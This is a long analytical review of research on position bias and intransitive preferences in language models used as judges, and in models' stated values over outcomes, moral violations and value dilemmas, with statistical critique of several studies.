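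*TrustJudge* found the same effect of pooling in sets of four answers. When disagreements between the two orders counted as ties, 11.7% of GPT-4o's sets contained a violation. Adding up the probabilities from both orders cut this to 2.8%. The rate was 20.3% for ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and 44.6% for a version trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Pooling reduced these rates to 3.8% and 11.4%. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged the reasoning version's ability to judge, so its higher rate may reflect that training more than reasoning in general.

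Cycles are impossible if the judge rates each answer separately and the researcher compares the average ratings. Wang and colleagues also compared the full distributions of ratings. This method can produce cycles, but it did so in at most 0.6% of triples.

Fewer cycles didn't always mean better judgments. Without reasoning, GPT-4o matched the preferred answers in RewardBench, a test set of paired answers, 90.5% of the time when it compared them directly and 88.0% when it scored them one at a time. Llama 3.1 8B did better with scores, at 79.3% against 68.6% for direct comparisons. On MT-Bench, reasoning slightly increased GPT-4o's violations in direct comparisons but raised its agreement with human verdicts from 85.9% to 87.3%.

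## Language models ranking school texts and essays

Chatbot answers rarely come with an independent measure of quality, so it is hard to check whether order matters mainly for pairs of similar quality. Brocai and Becker instead used texts that people had already rated. They took 200 excerpts from CLEAR, a collection of school reading texts that teachers had compared in pairs for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays from ASAP 2.0, which graders had scored from 1 to 6. Six small language models then judged pairs of these texts in both orders. Brocai and Becker counted a pair as a tie if a model's two verdicts disagreed.

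No model produced a strict cycle on either collection, but 3.6% to 29.3% of triples were tie-type violations. In the table, "closest" refers to roughly the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in human ratings, and "farthest" to roughly the quarter with the largest.

| Judge | Texts | Same verdict in both orders | Closest pairs | Farthest pairs | Tie-type violations | Correlation with human ranking |
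|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Excerpts | 78% | 72% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Excerpts | 80% | 66% | 96% | 9.5% | 0.83 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Excerpts | 79% | 70% | 92% | 6.2% | 0.76 |
| Ministral-3-14B | Excerpts | 84% | 73% | 97% | 4.1% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Excerpts | 22% | 9% | 46% | 27.2% | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Excerpts | 76% | 57% | 96% | 7.8% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Essays | 79% | 74% | 85% | 10.7% | 0.68 |
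| GPT-5.4-mini | Essays | 73% | 62% | 84% | 13.8% | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Essays | 78% | 65% | 94% | 7.1% | 0.73 |
| Ministral-3-14B | Essays | 83% | 77% | 94% | 3.6% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Essays | 34% | 19% | 53% | 29.3% | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Essays | 84% | 78% | 95% | 4.9% | 0.74 |

A constant position bonus should produce no strict cycles when both orders count equally, and none appeared. The samples were probably small, though. The paper doesn't give the number of triples, but all its percentages fit 243 triples of excerpts and 225 of essays. With samples of that size, a true rate of about 1% could still produce no observed cycles.

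Asking in both orders probably lowered Gemma-3-4B's rate of strict cycles. When its choice between two excerpts depended on their order, it almost always picked the one shown first. If it had seen each pair in only one order, chosen at random, a quarter of its tie-type violations would have become strict cycles, giving a strict-cycle rate of at least 6.8%.

When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict depended on the order of presentation, it favoured the first excerpt in 97% of cases for the reading texts, but the second essay in 97% of cases for the essays. This difference doesn't affect the violation counts, because a verdict that flips with the order is counted as a tie whichever position it favours.

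Violations rose with the flip rate across the twelve combinations of judge and collection, with a correlation of 0.928. Brocai and Becker conclude that intransitivity is largely the same indecision that the flip rate measures. Without the two results for Gemma-3-4B, the correlation falls to about 0.66, so the other five judges differ in ways that the flip rate doesn't capture.

### Why a flip between close texts costs little

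Brocai and Becker argue that most inconsistency occurs where it harms a ranking least. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the earlier noisy model without the position bonus. If the value gap between two texts is Δ in log-odds, the better text wins with probability σ(Δ) and loses with probability σ(−Δ). The logarithms of these probabilities differ by Δ, so a loss by the better text lowers the log-likelihood of the model's scores by Δ compared with a win. The better text wins 55% of the time at a gap of 0.2 and 95% of the time at a gap of 3, where a loss lowers the log-likelihood by 15 times as much.

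If every text is compared with every other equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows the number of wins. Any wrong verdict moves one win from one text to another, so an error between texts far apart in quality doesn't move a text 15 times as far down the ranking as an error between nearly equal ones. But random errors between nearly equal texts go in both directions and tend to cancel out, while errors between texts far apart always take a win from the better text and give it to the worse one. This brings the win totals closer together, so the remaining random errors can change the ranking more easily.

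In a simulation, Brocai and Becker gave judges the same rate of agreement with a simulated human, 60%, but placed their disagreements differently. Some judges disagreed equally often however far apart the two items were, and others disagreed mainly on pairs that were far apart. The more the disagreements fell on far pairs, the worse the judge's ranking matched the true one. The effect was smaller when overall agreement was higher, or when judges chose at random on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing.

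The simulation shows that pairwise agreement can mislead, but not that it misleads much in practice. All six real judges were more consistent on far pairs than on close ones, so none resembled the worst simulated judges.

The real judges give some support to the argument. How well a judge reproduced the human ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its consistency on far pairs and 0.25 with its consistency on close pairs. The correlations with overall consistency (0.56) and intransitivity (−0.61) were not statistically significant. These two correlations are moderate in size, though Brocai and Becker call them weak, and twelve results from only six models are too few to distinguish a moderate correlation from none.

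Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of excerpt pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet its ranking was not significantly worse. On far pairs, its share of consistent verdicts rose to 46%. Each text takes part in many comparisons, so even a minority of clear wins can separate the top of a list from the bottom.

However, GPT-5.4-nano's ranking of the excerpts was the second worst, so Gemma-3-4B only matched a weak model. The larger Gemma-3-12B was far more consistent and ranked both collections better. Gemma-3-4B's result shows that a very inconsistent judge can still produce a usable ranking, but the inconsistency may still have made its ranking worse.

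### Do flips depend only on the gap?

Two simple models give predictions to compare with the tie-type rates. The first assumes that values are evenly spread and that a pair flips whenever its value gap is smaller than a constant bonus. The flip rate f then determines the bonus, and the formula given earlier gives the rate of tie-type violations. The second model assumes that every pair is equally likely to flip, whatever the gap. A tie-type violation is a triple with exactly two ties, so its expected rate is 3f²(1 − f).

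The second prediction also gives a rate for outer ties, which is f(1 − f)² if the better text wins every pair that doesn't tie. A constant bonus would produce no outer ties.

| Judge and texts | Tie-type, constant bonus | Tie-type, flips ignore the gap | Tie-type, observed | Outer ties, flips ignore the gap | Outer ties, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, excerpts | 24.7% | 40.2% | 27.2% | 3.8% | 0% |
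| GPT-5.4-mini, excerpts | 2.9% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, excerpts | 4.1% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, essays | 23.2% | 44.4% | 29.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, essays | 5.1% | 16.0% | 13.8% | 14.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, essays | 3.2% | 10.5% | 10.7% | 13.1% | 4.9% |

Gemma-3-4B's rate on excerpts is consistent with a constant bonus. If the sample was 243 triples, the difference between 24.7% and 27.2% could easily be due to chance, but 40% is well outside the likely range.

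GPT-5.4-mini's rate on excerpts almost exactly matches the second prediction, but this must be a coincidence. If its flips did not depend on the gap, outer ties would make up about 13% of triples instead of 0.4%. Its verdict also flipped on 34% of the closest pairs but only 4% of the farthest.

A constant bonus doesn't explain GPT-5.4-mini's result either. Assuming that the values are normally distributed rather than evenly spread raises the prediction only from 2.9% to about 3.3%.

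Order may matter more for some texts than for others, but this would not explain outer ties or strict cycles if each text adds its own amount, w, to the bonus. As with a constant bonus, both are impossible. A beats B in both orders exactly when the gap exceeds w_A + w_B. If A beats B and B beats C, the gap from A to C exceeds w_A + 2w_B + w_C. It therefore also exceeds w_A + w_C, so A must beat C.

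Tie-type violations can be much more common, because one hard-to-place text may tie with many others. In the extreme case, about 10.6% of texts would tie with every other text and no other pairs would tie. The flip rate would then be 20%, matching GPT-5.4-mini's, and 25% of triples would be tie-type violations. A milder version of this pattern could produce the observed 9.5%.

The published rates can't confirm this explanation, but counting the ties for each text would test it. Alternatively, the sampled triples may have contained a higher proportion of close pairs than the whole collection, in which case the overall flip rate would be the wrong starting point for both predictions.

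### Two wins and an outer tie

GPT-5.4-nano's outer ties on essays are harder to explain by a stable position bonus. They made up 4.9% of triples (about 11 of 225). No other combination exceeded 0.9%, which would be two triples.

This judge also reversed its verdict on 26% of the essay pairs with the closest human ratings and 15% of the pairs with the most distant ratings, the smallest difference for any judge. If essays with distant ratings tie almost as often as essays with close ones, A can tie with C even though A beats B and B beats C.

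Random variation may partly explain the outer ties on essays. The OpenAI models can't be made fully deterministic, and GPT-5.4-nano's order-dependent verdicts on essays were split, with 21% favouring the first essay and 79% the second. But its order-dependent verdicts on excerpts were split more evenly, and outer ties there were only 0.8%. A bonus that is unusually large for certain pairs could also explain the pattern. Repeating the 11 triples would show whether the outer ties are stable. Stable ties still wouldn't show that the judge has cyclic values, since no triple formed a strict cycle.

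Brocai and Becker cite *TrustJudge* as finding that ties account for 85% to 90% of transitivity violations. *TrustJudge* reports 84.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 89.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, so the range is correct but covers only two models from the same family. The range also understates the role of ties, because the remaining "circular" violations include outer ties. In Brocai and Becker's own results, the tie-type share of violations ranges from 69% for GPT-5.4-nano on essays to 100% for several other judges.

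### Is inconsistency on close pairs worth removing?

*TrustJudge* treats these violations as a defect to fix. Adding up the judge's probabilities, instead of recording disagreements as ties, reduced violations and raised agreement with the reference verdicts from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

Part of this improvement may come from the scoring rule. A tie always counts as wrong when the reference has a winner, so even breaking ties with a coin flip would raise the score. But coin flips would bring back strict cycles, whereas adding the probabilities removed most violations. This suggests that many of the ties did hide a preference.

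*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues that close pairs matter because some uses of judges consist almost entirely of them. In rejection sampling, for example, a model writes several answers and a judge picks the best. To imitate this, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write six answers to each of 650 questions. They also tested judges on an easier set, in which the six answers came from models of very different ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was 7.2% on the easier set and 25.0% on the close answers. GPT-5-Chat's rose from 14.3% to 43.6%.

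The same study found that judges with higher flip rates also made more errors on established benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 for LLMBar and 0.89 for RewardBench 2. The LLMBar comparison used flip rates from the easier set, so it supports Brocai and Becker's finding that inconsistency on clearly different answers predicts errors.

People were also inconsistent on the close answers. When different annotators judged the two orders, their verdicts disagreed for 33.2% of pairs, a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. That figure includes ordinary disagreement between people as well as any order bias, but it supports the view that many of these pairs are hard to rank.

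The dispute depends largely on what the judgments are for. Choosing the slightly worse of two similar answers does little harm in a single case. But if a model learns only from comparisons between its own similar answers, those small differences are all it has to learn from. *TrustJudge* offers indirect evidence that finer distinctions help. When the researchers selected training examples using a 100-point scale and the judge's full probabilities, instead of a 5-point score, the trained Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 20.9% to 24.2%. But this experiment changed how the judge scored single answers and didn't test the effect of removing intransitivity.

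Repairing the cycles afterwards seems to achieve little. Gupta and Kumar reversed the smallest set of verdicts that would remove all cycles from rankings of eight summarisation systems. Compared with counting wins, this brought the ranking closer to the human one for one judge, moved it further away for another and made no difference for two. Each change swapped only one pair of systems, so the test could hardly have detected a small benefit.

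Close comparisons also matter when a ranking has a cut-off. Xu and colleagues, who tested fifteen judges for a bias towards wordy answers, point out that when the goal is to find the best k items, effort spent on items far from the cut-off is wasted. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more, both as judges improve and in leaderboards of similar models.

But errors in comparing items of very different quality can decide a close contest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing two human votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model, either Vicuna-13B or StripedHyena-Nous-7B. It took first place when those votes were removed.

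When a ranking determines who gets housing or emergency care, Pokharel and colleagues see a fairness problem even if the list as a whole is fairly accurate, because a person's place can depend arbitrarily on how an algorithm resolves contradictory judgments. Choosing the model with the fewest cycles doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. In their experiments, Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen2.5-7B produced the most stable rankings on all four, despite having the most cycles on three.

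## Preferences over states of the world: low cycle rates and a later challenge

Researchers have looked for cycles in language models' apparent preferences over states of the world, as well as in their judgments of texts. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times at temperature 1. They also swapped the two outcomes and pooled the answers from both orders. "A" always marked the first outcome, so position bias and label bias acted as a single bias.

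Mazeika and colleagues then drew triples of outcomes at random and measured how often a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. The rate fell as models became more capable, and it was below 1% for the largest ones. A single set of values also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. They conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. The models they tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

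### What a rate below 1% can hide

A rate under 1% is far below the 25% baseline, so these models were not choosing at random on every pair. But a model can reach such a rate without ranking similar outcomes.

Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five tiers of 100. It always prefers an outcome from a higher tier, and it picks between two outcomes from the same tier with equal probability. Three outcomes can then form a cycle only if they share a tier, because otherwise one of them beats both of the others or loses to both. Each tier contains 161,700 triples, so 808,500 of the 20.7 million triples (3.9%) lie within one tier. On average, a quarter of these form cycles, which gives an overall rate of 0.98%.

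| Equal tiers | Pairs decided by coin flip | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.98% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.24% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.06% |

Pooling the two orders can hide even more, because it turns pairs decided by position into ties, which can't form strict cycles. A model with a strong position bias can therefore still have a cycle rate near zero. The cycle rate among closely valued outcomes would be more informative, especially alongside the flip rate.

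The researchers' choice of pairs might make their result stronger than this suggests. To estimate values with fewer questions, they asked mainly about pairs of outcomes whose estimated values were close. If the sampled triples came from those pairs, close outcomes were overrepresented and a cycle rate below 1% is more impressive. It's unclear whether the triples did come from those pairs, because the paper refers to an appendix for the method of counting cycles, but that appendix covers only robustness checks. It's also unclear how the count treated ties.

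Those robustness checks have a similar limitation. Judged by correlation, the estimated values for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely changed when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. But when the full set of outcomes spans a wide range of values, the correlation can stay high even if many outcomes with similar values swap ranks.

### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

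GPT-4o sometimes answered "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" when it gave the same letter in both. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Pooling the two orders counts such answers as an even split between the options, which made the fitted values better at predicting held-out choices.

Their example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o chose the car over $1,000 and chose $10,000 over the car, whichever option was listed first. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders.

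The bonus model predicts the same three results without assuming that GPT-4o is indifferent. GPT-4o may slightly prefer either the car or the $3,000, but by less than the bonus for "A". Better predictions also don't favor one explanation over the other, because pooling removes the bonus in both cases.

Testing sums between $3,000 and $10,000 would help distinguish exact indifference from a small preference. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should prefer $4,000 to the car. If it answered "A" in both orders at $4,000 too, the car would tie with both sums, although the model would presumably choose $4,000 over $3,000. This tie-type violation would show that GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when it has a small preference as well as when it is indifferent.

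In an online discussion of the paper, critics also objected to the forced choice. They argued that a person who thinks the question is flawed, or would rather choose neither option, still has to pick one, and that the pick may have little to do with what they would actually do. The researchers replied that forced choices are common in behavioural economics and that a random utility model correctly represents arbitrary picks as indifference.

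The critics answered that this doesn't show the results would hold in other settings, such as a long conversation or a task with real consequences. The researchers pointed out that the values stayed stable when they asked the questions after long software-engineering logs, and argued that preferences about hypothetical outcomes are worth studying anyway. Their defence deals with indifference, but it doesn't show how a model would choose when something is at stake.

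One critic suggested treating "this outcome, shown in the favoured position" as a separate option and estimating how much value the position adds. This would measure the position's effect on the same scale as the outcomes, so we could tell whether it is larger than the value of a kayak or a human life.

### Better and worse versions of one outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) directly tested closely related outcomes. They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property at a time, to make seven-step "ladders". In an example from the online summary by their research group, MINT, the lowest step is a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. The middle step is a person being happy for ten minutes, and the highest is happiness more intense than any the person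 has felt before.

After GPT-5.5 checked the 146 ladders, the researchers kept 100. For each of these, GPT-5.5 had put all seven steps in the intended order and picked the better of two steps at least 95% of the time. Sixteen model configurations then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. The researchers ran each comparison ten times in each order at temperature 0 and pooled the 20 answers.

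If a model prefers happiness to the alligator's survival, it should also prefer more intense happiness to the alligator's survival. The share of answers favouring the ladder should therefore never fall as the steps get better. Ajayi and colleagues call this strict monotonicity, although it allows the share to stay the same. A single decrease makes the seven-step curve fail.

When models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of the curves were monotonic. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the earlier study overstated how coherent these preferences are.

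The 40.5% failure rate isn't comparable with a cycle rate below 1%. Each curve has six adjacent pairs of steps, and a decrease at any of them can make it fail. If decreases were independent and equally likely at each pair, a rate of about 8% per pair would produce the observed average. These tests also focus on outcomes that are close by design, whereas the outcomes in most random triples from the set of 500 are probably much further apart.

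A decrease also isn't necessarily a cycle. Suppose a model chooses happiness over the alligator 90% of the time and intense happiness over the alligator 80% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, but the majorities still rank intense happiness first, happiness second and the alligator last. A strict cycle occurs only if the share falls from above one half to below it. MINT uses GLM-4.5 Hybrid as an example, whose preference for happiness over the alligator fell at two points on the ladder, but the 59.5% average counts every decrease, whether or not it crosses one half.

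### What the monotonicity score rewards

A model that always answered "A" would score 100% on this measure, because its pooled share would be exactly one half at every step and so would never fall. A model that always preferred the alligator would also score 100%, because its share would stay at zero.

This matters for comparing models because Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but the fewest curves with a statistically significant upward trend. The table shows the six models the researchers tested both with and without reasoning.

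| Model | Monotonic, no reasoning | Monotonic, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

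Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes values more coherent, and it did raise the score for five of the six models. But the share of curves with a clear upward trend fell for all six, so part of the improvement may come from flatter curves, which pass easily, rather than from better ordering.

GLM-4.5 Base, a version without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, has the lowest score, 10.1%. The paper attributes this to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but its own test found an upward trend in 87.4% of that model's curves. The scoring method may explain the low score better. The researchers read this model's answer probabilities, and if the curves used those probabilities directly, exact ties would be rare and even a tiny dip would count as a failure.

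### Could near-indifference explain the decreases?

A constant position bonus can't explain them, because with such a bonus the true share never falls as the steps improve when both orders count equally. Any decrease would be a sampling error.

Sampling error could be large if the trials were independent. If a model is equally likely to choose either option at two neighbouring steps, 20 trials per step produce a false decrease 44% of the time. Two such steps in every curve would therefore be enough to match the observed failure rate. The share would fall from above one half to below it in only 17% of these pairs.

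But the trials weren't independent. At temperature 0, asking the same question ten times may add almost no information. Temperature 0 also makes random sampling a weaker explanation, although some models' answers still vary at that setting, especially if they write out their reasoning first.

Small differences in wording could have a similar effect. Suppose a model has almost no preference between two options, and the exact wording of each step tips its answer one way or the other, separately in each order. If each answer is like a coin flip whose result the model repeats in all ten trials, the pooled share drops from one step to the next 31% of the time. Most of these drops start or end at a tie. The share drops from one to zero, which makes a strict cycle, between only 6% of all neighbouring steps. More repetitions wouldn't lower these rates, because the wording stays the same.

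The share could also fall if the position bonus differs between steps. If a model chooses one step over the alternative in both orders, but at the next step a larger bonus makes it choose whichever option is in the favored position, the share falls from one to one half.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures are real, partly because models "commit decisively" in individual comparisons, with shares near zero or one. This is evidence against position deciding most answers, since that would give shares of one half. But at temperature 0, a model with only a 51% preference for an option would also look decisive.

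They also argue that simple noise would affect every topic equally, whereas monotonicity without reasoning ranged from 38% for personal freedom to 68% for life and species. But near-indifference would cause more failures on topics where the ladder and the alternatives are close in value. The topic averages are also based on few ladders: three for personal freedom, four for life and species, and one for religion.

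Their best evidence is the 97.3% accuracy in direct comparisons, which shows that models can tell the steps apart. Even if every error involved neighbouring steps, models would have chosen the better neighbour about 90% of the time. If the same scale of values and level of noise applied to every comparison, such clear differences should rarely disappear when models compare each step with an alligator. A simple version of near-indifference therefore doesn't fit the data.

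However, comparing two versions of the same sentence is probably much easier than comparing happiness with an animal's life. A model may correctly rank one feeling as more intense than another but weigh both inconsistently against an alligator's life. Weak preferences between the ladder and the alternative could cause many of the failures, even though the model ranks the ladder perfectly.

The curves were also close to monotonic overall. Non-decreasing curves fit them with an average R² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit, though curves that only fall can also score well on this measure. In 95.1% of tests, the step's place on the ladder helped predict held-out choices. Ajayi and colleagues take this to show that the models respond to the ladder but don't order it consistently. We would also expect these results from a stable ranking with some noise or wording effects.

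The paper defines checks that could help separate these explanations, such as counting decreases too large to be explained by sampling error, but doesn't report their results. The checks also treat the 20 answers as independent, so a fall from 20 wins to 10 would count as significant, although it could come from one changed answer repeated ten times. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring steps and suggest testing how distinct the steps seem to people.

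The most useful missing figure is how often the share falls from above one half to below it. To rule out a wording effect, the researchers could paraphrase each step and check whether the same decrease appears again.

### Letting the model decline to choose

Another way to detect weak preferences is to include neutral answers among the options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority when they conflict. The models could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended on the situation. These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers.

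The researchers also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which different values supported different actions. With neutral options available, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still usually chose an action, while versions of Mistral 3 8B almost never did.

The models' stated values better predicted their forced choices in the dilemmas when the models could give neutral answers about those values. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the researchers allowed neutral answers and excluded those answers from the ranking. This suggests that when the models had to choose between abstract values, their answers mixed weak or arbitrary picks with real priorities.

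But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Too few clear choices remained to produce a reliable ranking.

Mahajan and colleagues didn't measure cycles, but leaving out neutral answers would automatically lower the number of cycles, because a triple can form a strict cycle only if the model gives a non-neutral answer for all three pairs. If a model gave one answer per pair and a random 48.2% of its answers were neutral, only about 14% of triples would meet this condition. A study that offers neutral options should therefore report cycles as a share of the triples that meet it.

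The neutral rates may also be biased. The "equal" and "depends" options always came last, as C and D, so a model that favours later options or those letters would seem more neutral than it is. Varying their position would show how much this affects the rates.

"Equal" means a tie, but a model that answers "depends" may have a strong preference in each particular situation. Counting both as indifference could create apparent tie-type violations when the question just leaves out details that would determine the model's choice.

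Neutral options could also directly test whether a model answers "A" in both orders because it is indifferent. A researcher could again offer GPT-4o the choice between $3,000 and a car, this time with "equal" as a third answer, and gradually raise the sum. If GPT-4o answered "equal" only around one sum, but answered "A" in both orders over a much wider range when it had to choose, the forced answers would have failed to reveal small preferences.

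## Moral violations ranked by five language models

Wasson and colleagues also forced their models to choose, but they reported the results for each presentation order separately, so readers can see how changing the order affects a whole ranking.

The experiment used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the values people weigh when judging right and wrong: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each principle had six short descriptions of someone violating it. The descriptions were sorted into six blocks, from the most severe acts to the mildest. Each block has seven acts, which make 21 pairs.

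For every pair, the researchers asked the models which of "Situation 1" and "Situation 2" was morally worse, then swapped the two acts and asked again. The first act always had the label "1", so position bias and label bias combine into a single bonus.

Wasson and colleagues queried GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026, all with reasoning switched off. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models. The researchers read the probabilities that each model gave to "1" and "2" as the first token of its reply, rather than counting repeated answers. The five models, six blocks and two orders gave 60 sets of 21 probabilities, with no sampling error.

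### Three tests of a ranking

Each set faced three tests:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity**, which the paper calls the weak utility model. One ranking must match the more probable answer in all 21 pairs.
- **The 90% version**, or high certainty model. One ranking must match every pair, and the model must give each matching answer a probability of at least 0.9.
- **Random utility.** Some mixture of rankings must reproduce all 21 probabilities. With seven options, checking every triple isn't enough, so a program searched for a suitable mixture of all 5,040 possible rankings.

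The last column of the table counts the violating triples in the paper's list of results, out of 35 in each set.

| Model | Weak transitivity (of 12 sets) | 90% version | Random utility | Violating triples (of 420) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
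| All (of 60 sets) | 36 | 8 | 13 | 39 of 2,100 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' moral choices have only partial and unstable structure. The first test is strict, though, because a single cyclic triple is enough to fail a set, and 15 of the 24 sets that failed had only one. A triple can also fail by a tiny margin, since the test depends only on whether each probability is above or below one half. The models' choices were far more consistent than coin flips. With seven options, coin-flip majorities form a ranking only 0.24% of the time, so 60 sets would be expected to contain about 0.14 rankings, but the models produced 36. Coin flips would also produce an average of 8.75 cyclic triples per set, compared with 0.65 for the models.

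A model can fail the random utility test by being too decisive. Llama 4's answers to the third block in the original order passed the 90% test but failed this one. If a model chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.99, any mixture of rankings that matches those choices must put A above C at least 98% of the time, whereas the 90% test requires only 90%. When choices are this close to certain, the result can also depend on how much rounding error the program tolerates, which the paper doesn't report.

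Comparing the models with people needs similar care. Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) ran the human study on which this one is modelled, *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, and found that all 28 participants' choices were consistent with both the weak test and random utility. But the human tests allow for sampling error, because a person's probabilities have to be estimated from repeated answers. A model's probabilities are exact, so it fails even if one is 0.499 where it should be 0.5.

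### What reversing the order changed

Reversing the order changed whether weak transitivity held in 8 of the 30 combinations of model and block, and whether random utility held in 5. In 26, it changed the ranking or the list of violating triples.

That last figure combines trivial changes with enormous ones. In 14 combinations the model gave a ranking in both orders, so we can count how many of the 21 pairs changed places:

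| Model | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Pairs that changed, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 0, 0, 2, 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 1, 3, 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4, 5 | 17, 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1, 4 | 20, 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 20 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek swapped at most three pairs, while the other three models reversed almost the whole ranking.

The paper's main example is Grok's fourth block:

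| Place | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | Swerving to run over a squirrel | Cancelling a blind date on seeing the woman |
| 2 | Eating pizza off a dead body | Ignoring a parental curfew |
| 3 | Telling a girlfriend to convert | Sponsoring a bake sale for a rival team |
| 4 | Cheating strangers at cards | Cheating strangers at cards |
| 5 | Ignoring a parental curfew | Telling a girlfriend to convert |
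| 6 | Cancelling a blind date on seeing the woman | Swerving to run over a squirrel |
| 7 | Sponsoring a bake sale for a rival team | Eating pizza off a dead body |

Only three pairs kept the same winner. The squirrel still ranked as worse than the pizza, and the curfew and the blind date both ranked as worse than the bake sale.

Pokharel and colleagues recommend measuring consistency within a run separately from agreement between runs, because a judge can have one without the other. They measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, all divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and exactly opposite rankings have a τ of −1. Grok's fourth block contains no cycles in either order, but its two rankings agree on only 3 of 21 pairs, so τ is (3 − 18)/21, or −0.71.

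Passing the 90% test doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking either. Grok's only set to pass was the first block in reversed order. All 21 answers in that set had a probability of at least 0.9, yet they ranked an ambassador's joke about stupid Americans as the worst violation and a man stopping his wife from leaving home as the least wrong.

### Can position explain the reversal?

A position bonus can produce a perfect ranking. If the two acts in every pair appear in the order of a single list, a model that always picks the first act reproduces that list, and swapping the acts in each pair reverses it. Such a model would pass all three tests in both orders without having any moral preferences. If a coin flip decided the order of each pair instead, the model's choices would form a ranking only 0.24% of the time.

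The right baseline therefore depends on which act came first in each pair, which Wasson and colleagues don't report. If position caused the reversals in Grok's and Gemini's rankings, the order within pairs must have roughly followed a single list of the acts, because choosing the order separately for each pair would have produced cycles.

Even with a list, a constant bonus doesn't fit Grok's fourth block. The squirrel beat the pizza in both orders, and the blind date beat the bake sale in both orders. The first semiorder condition on four options then requires that either the squirrel beat the bake sale in both orders or the blind date beat the pizza in both orders, but both of those pairs flipped. The condition applies here because the probabilities contain no sampling error.

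The bonus could differ between pairs, but that wouldn't explain why Grok's original ranking matches GPT-5.2's ranking of the same acts on 20 of the 21 pairs. GPT-5.2's ranking of that block didn't change with the order. If position decided 18 of Grok's 21 answers, its original ranking should mostly reflect the order of the list, and a randomly ordered list would match GPT-5.2's ranking that closely only 0.14% of the time.

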